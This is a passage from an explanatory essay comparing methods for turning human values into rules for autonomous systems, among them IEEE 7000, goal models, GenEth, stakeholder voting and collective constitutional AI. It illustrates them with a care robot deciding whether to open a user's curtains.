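| Learning from cases | Ethicists' verdicts and scores for each duty | A general rule for choosing between two actions | In the verdicts and scores |
| Voting | Many people's preferences between options | A ranking of the options in each decision | In choosing the voters and options, and in each vote |
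| Public principles for language models | Statements from the public and votes on them | A list of principles and a model trained on it | In the votes, and in moderating and selecting statements |

The conflict between autonomy and privacy over the curtains shows how differently they work.

### From values to requirements in IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000-2021 is a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE for addressing ethical concerns during system design. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the same standard in its international edition. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

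1. The team describes what the system will do and studies the place where people will use it.
2. Stakeholders answer three questions, based on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. They consider which values the system would help or harm if many people used it, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which of their own priorities they want society to keep. A culture with its own ethical tradition gets a fourth question.
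3. The team groups the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the qualities that support or undermine each one, such as informed consent. It fills any gaps from law and philosophy.
4. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values.
5. The team turns each pair of value and quality into an *ethical value requirement*. For informed consent, this might be that users can consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and that a layperson can understand.
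6. The team looks for threats that could stop the system from meeting each requirement, and designs a control for each threat.

A *value register* links every control to its requirement and core value by number.

For the dressing robot, a privacy requirement could be that nobody outside can see the user undressed. The request for daylight would then count as a threat. The robot could refuse the request, but the care company could also fit net curtains before it delivers the robot. The standard encourages the second kind of answer because its requirements can apply to the organisation as well as the machine. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example of a fashion shop, an app lets older customers call for help, so the shop also has to hire enough staff to answer them. A team writing SLEEC rules is more likely to miss the net curtains because it focuses on what the robot should do.

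The ranking is less helpful. It determines which value takes priority across the whole system, even though Spiekermann and Winkler say that the standard does not treat core values as trade-offs. If privacy ranks above autonomy, the team can't tell from the ranking alone whether a high hedge or a panicking user should make a difference. The team could write those details into the requirements, but that would be much the same work as writing SLEEC exceptions.

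The standard also starts differently from the 2022 method. Spiekermann and Winkler warn against beginning with a published list of principles, because the list may influence what people notice. In the fashion shop, students who had read such a list identified privacy as the main issue with tracking customers' location. Another group, who had not read it, visited the shop, talked to older customers, and decided that helpfulness mattered most. This is weak evidence against lists, since the visit alone could explain the difference. The standard uses laws and guidelines later, at the ranking stage, where they could move privacy above helpfulness again.

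The process produces a lot of values. Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 on average. For a telemedicine start-up, students found 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 positive values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler also say that the approach detects ten times as many possible harms as ordinary development. However, Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler was a member. A long list of values also doesn't show that the finished product was better.

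*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied the approach to conversations with a career-counselling chatbot to find out which values the chatbot undermined. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes the IEEE standards as highly developer-centred. A resident would therefore depend on the care company's willingness to follow a voluntary standard.

### Goal models for normative requirements

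*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* keeps SLEEC rules but adds a model of the goals behind them. It argues that rules alone don't show what stakeholders wanted or how a rule relates to the system's other functions. The model has *functional goals* for what the system is meant to do, *normative goals* for the values it should uphold, and *adaptation goals* for how it should adjust when circumstances change.

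The example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs to detect emergencies. One of its normative goals is *Vital Signs Consent*, which is recorded with its sources (regulations and medical ethics), type (ethical, legal and social), principle (autonomy) and proxy (assent or consent). People break each goal into tasks, such as telling the patient what the monitoring is for. Software then translates the goals and tasks into SLEEC rules, and LEGOS-SLEEC checks the rules.

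The record also defines the goal twice, once in words and once in logic. In words, the system may monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. The logical version is:

∀*s* ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ *s* ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(*s*)

The formula bans an unauthorised sensor only if the patient has given full consent. If the patient has given partial consent or none, it bans nothing, although these patients most need the protection. The mistake is at least easy to find when the two versions are side by side.

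In a preliminary evaluation, LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict that arises when a patient limits their consent while the system is tracking them outdoors. The new consent profile forbids the tracking, but another rule requires it. Two experts in requirements engineering and the network's engineer met to resolve this. The engineer said switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

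The researchers count this as a successful negotiation, but the patient had asked for less monitoring and the sensors would keep collecting data. Nobody in the meeting represented patients. Anonymising the data may also conflict with the system's purpose, since an alarm is of little use if nobody knows which patient is ill.

A goal model of the curtain case would link autonomy to the duty to open the curtains, and visual privacy to the refusal. If someone later deleted the refusal, the model would show that visual privacy had lost its protection, but would not prevent the deletion.

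### Learning a principle from agreed cases

A team can also start from verdicts on particular cases and look for the principle behind them. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson took this approach in a series of programs. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes one that learns from an ethicist through dialogue.

The ethicist enters a case with two possible actions into GenEth and scores each action on the relevant duties, with a positive score if it satisfies the duty and a negative score if it violates it. In one case, a driver keeps drifting out of their lane and nothing is ahead. If the car takes control, it scores 1 for staying in the lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. If it leaves the driver in control, these scores are −1 and 1. Ethicists prefer that the car take control, so GenEth subtracts the second action's scores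 from the first's and records +2 for staying in the lane and −2 for autonomy.

GenEth then uses *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit examples. It begins with a rule so general that every action is preferable to every other. It raises the minimum differences in the rule until it no longer gives any wrong answers, and adds alternative conditions if it has lost any right ones. From six driving cases, it learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

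- It does better by at least 1 on staying in the lane.
- It does better by at least 1 on preventing a collision.
- It does better by at least 1 on preventing imminent harm to people.
- It does better by at least 1 on keeping to the speed limit, and is no more than 1 worse on preventing harm.
- It is no more than 1 worse on any of four duties: staying in the lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

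This rule fits all six cases but can contradict itself in a new one. Suppose there is an object ahead, the driver isn't reacting, and the car could take control and swerve into the next lane. With scores like those above, taking control is preferable because it is 2 better on preventing a collision, but leaving the driver in control is also preferable because it is 2 better on staying in the lane. Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine the rule, and a case like this one would do so if someone thought of it.

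The curtain rule needs only three cases. The scores here are invented, and each number is the difference in favour of the preferred action:

| User's state | Preferred action | Autonomy | Privacy | Psychological well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed and calm | Open | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Undressed and calm | Keep shut | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Open | +2 | −2 | +2 |

One rule that fits these cases is for the robot to choose the action that is better for well-being, using privacy to break a tie and the user's request to break any remaining tie. This gives the same results as the finished SLEEC rule in all four of its cases. But the ethical choice is now made in the third verdict, and the objections to opening the curtains for a distressed user apply just as strongly to that verdict.

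GenEth would be useful for finding inconsistencies. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to find another difference between the cases or change a verdict. For example, a team that entered fifth-floor cases for both of the York curtain rules would have to explain why height matters in only one rule.

### How GenEth did against ethicists

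Anderson and Anderson tested rules from four domains by putting 28 questions to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. (The paper says there were 28 questions in each domain, but 140 answers from five people means 28 in all.)

That figure overstates how well GenEth performed. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with all of GenEth's answers. The other four agreed with GenEth in 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. Each question had two possible actions, so guessing would match an ethicist about half the time. Still, GenEth never disagreed with a majority of the ethicists.

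Most of the disagreement was about whether a healthcare worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept the patient's decision. The York medication case raises almost the same question. The method therefore had the least agreement to learn from on one of the questions where designers of care robots most need help.

Anderson and Anderson accept this limit. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they argue that a machine should not act autonomously in a domain where there is no consensus about what it ought to do. If ethicists disagreed about the distressed user, the robot would have to leave the curtains to a person. This policy is cautious, but it may leave the user without help if they have a robot because nobody else is there.

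GenEth began as a program for recording ethicists' judgements. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that GenEth's developers later connected it to a simulated robot. The robot chose between six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer.

### Letting people's models vote

A voting system doesn't require stakeholders to agree. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) designed one for a service that delivers donated food. The service had to decide which organisation should receive each donation, and this often meant choosing between efficiency and fairness. Three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers took part.

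Each participant helped build a computer model of their own views, and the models voted on their behalf. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that each model ranked the options and the rankings were combined using the *Borda rule*, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking and selects the one with the most points. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved the fairness of the procedure. These results are encouraging, but the group was small, and participants' confidence in a model does not guarantee that it would predict their next decision correctly.

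Suppose 11 models vote on what the dressing robot should do when a calm but undressed user asks for the curtains to be opened:

| Number of models | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keep shut | Offer a dressing gown first | Open |
| 4 | Open | Offer a dressing gown first | Keep shut |
| 2 | Offer a dressing gown first | Open | Keep shut |

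The dressing gown wins with 13 points to 10 for each of the others, although only two models ranked it first. The Borda rule is good at finding compromises like this one. But if nobody had put the dressing gown on the list, opening the curtains would have won by six votes to five. The models can only vote on the options they are given, so whoever writes the list has a good deal of power.

The models also vote on actions without giving reasons. A majority's conclusion could still contradict the reasons a majority accepts, as List and Pettit describe, but nobody would see the contradiction.

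The user has only one of the 11 votes on a decision about their own bedroom window. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) notes that voting gives a clear decision and, if the votes aren't weighted, counts everyone's preference equally, but may lead to bad outcomes when participants have very unequal power. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* considers extending voting to AI systems built from separate models that different people contribute, but doesn't implement it. It also mentions weighting votes by contribution, which could let a hospital that supplied ten models outvote a patient who supplied none.

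### Written principles from the public

*Constitutional AI* is a way of training a language model to follow a written list of principles, called its *constitution*. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a constitution based on contributions from the public. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, representative in age, gender, income and location, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

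Participants proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and anything offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275 statements. Software then divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. (The paper gives the group sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the number of participants.)

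The researchers scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group *g* would agree with it:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

GAC stands for *group-aware consensus*. Suppose 90 relatives and carers form one group and ten users of dressing robots form another:

| Statement | Relatives and carers who agree | Users who agree | Everyone who agrees | GAC |
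|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the curtains shut for an undressed user, even if they ask | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 0.38 |
| Explain any refusal | 90% | 88% | 89.8% | 0.79 |

About 90% of the participants support each statement, but only the second would have entered the constitution. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in a constitution by the AI company Anthropic. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

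*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority". The objection is only partly fair. A statement needs the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group to reach 0.723, so a large group can't impose its view on a small one. But this protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If 1,002 members of the public voted on the curtains, the few who need help with dressing would probably be absorbed into one of two large groups. Using more groups would protect more people but make it harder for any statement to be accepted. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five.

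A larger problem for rule-writers is that the score favours statements nobody objects to. "Protect people's privacy" and "respect people's choices" would probably both pass, but a statement that puts one above the other at the window probably would not. The model would then have to resolve the conflict itself. The 2022 method starts with roughly the list of principles that this process produces.

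Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as the second in tests of language, mathematics, and helpful and harmless behaviour. On contentious topics, the first tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. Much more capable models have since replaced both, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

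Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely a model follows its constitution, so their study left that question open. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle. It also cites earlier research in which specific principles steered the details of a model's behaviour better than general ones did. That finding is a reason to keep the kind of detail that the consensus score tends to remove.

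### Stating when to hand over

None of these methods gives much guidance on when a machine should stop and let a person decide. Engineers already define an *operational design domain* for self-driving vehicles, which is the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, in which a vehicle can operate safely by itself. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to include values.

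Their *value-aligned operational design domain* lists the goals that the vehicle may trade off and any order of priority among them. It also sets conditions for entering, remaining in and leaving the domain, and specifies who takes over when the vehicle leaves. Each condition has a level of confidence that the vehicle must reach.

In their motorway example, the car may choose for itself between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic. It can enter the domain if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds, and stay in it as long as it doesn't plan to leave within 30. (The gap between the two presumably keeps the car from switching in and out as an exit approaches.) The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within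 30 seconds, it hands over control.

The car also has to work out how long it can wait for an answer, and prepare a fallback in case none comes. This is sensible for slow conflicts. But in another of Rakow's examples, a dog runs into the road and the car has a fraction of a second to choose between hitting the dog, hitting a barrier and swerving towards another car. No driver could take over in time, so people have to settle the priorities beforehand.

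The conflict over the curtains is a slow one. The robot could act alone if the user was dressed, or was undressed but calm. If it became 70% confident that the user was both undressed and highly distressed, it could call the support team by voice and keep the curtains shut for up to two minutes while it waited. A SLEEC rule could include the same handover, but the domain requires designers to specify how confident the robot must be before handing over.

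Rakow and colleagues do not report testing the idea, and they leave open what it means for a vehicle to uphold a value. They suggest, among other options, counting how often it does so, for example by requiring it to put the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance it travels. Under a similar standard, a robot that helps people dress could violate their privacy in nearly half of its sessions, which suggests that frequency is the wrong measure for some values.

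### Comparing the families with SLEEC rules

Each of these evaluations tested one method on its own kind of problem. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) discusses a workflow for turning principles into rules, the Andersons' earlier programs and a voting system as related work, but does not test them against each other. A comparison therefore has to rely mostly on how the methods work.

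IEEE 7000's value register or a goal model would best show why the robot refused a request, because both link a requirement to the value behind it. GenEth can identify the condition that decided the refusal and the cases that condition came from. SLEEC records are nearly as good, although they mark gains and losses without showing how serious they were. A vote shows what people preferred but not why. A constitution is easy to read, but it is hard to show that a particular principle produced a particular answer.

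The order is almost reversed for cases that nobody foresaw. A language model can apply "protect people's privacy" to a window cleaner no one had mentioned. GenEth and the voting models can also handle a new case if someone describes it in terms they use. A robot with SLEEC rules applies its default and opens the curtains for a dressed user, even with a window cleaner outside. However, a method that always gives an answer will sometimes give a bad one, as GenEth's driving rule does in the swerving case. People can read a SLEEC rule and see which exceptions it lacks, which is harder with a trained model.

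IEEE 7000 probably demands the most work. The technology chief of a UNICEF platform told Spiekermann that the standard would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. It may also require a company to give up suppliers who won't open their systems to inspection. In the telemedicine case, managers had already fixed the purpose of the business and were less willing to change it. GenEth needed only six cases to learn a driving rule, but its users have to find ethicists who agree with one another and will score every duty. The participants in Huang and colleagues' study cast only about 38 votes each, so most of the work fell on the researchers. Writing SLEEC rules takes an intermediate amount of work, and a small team can do it for one machine without reorganising the company.

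The clearest advantage of SLEEC rules is how they can treat minorities. In a vote, a person with an unusual need has to persuade others or be outvoted. GenEth consults ethicists and gives the people affected no direct say. Under IEEE 7000, stakeholders can raise any value, but executives help decide how high it ranks. In the SLEEC process, a single user can get an exception added without winning a vote. For example, she might explain that she wants the curtains open while she dresses because being shut in frightens her. But the 2022 method doesn't guarantee that the team will invite her or take her seriously.
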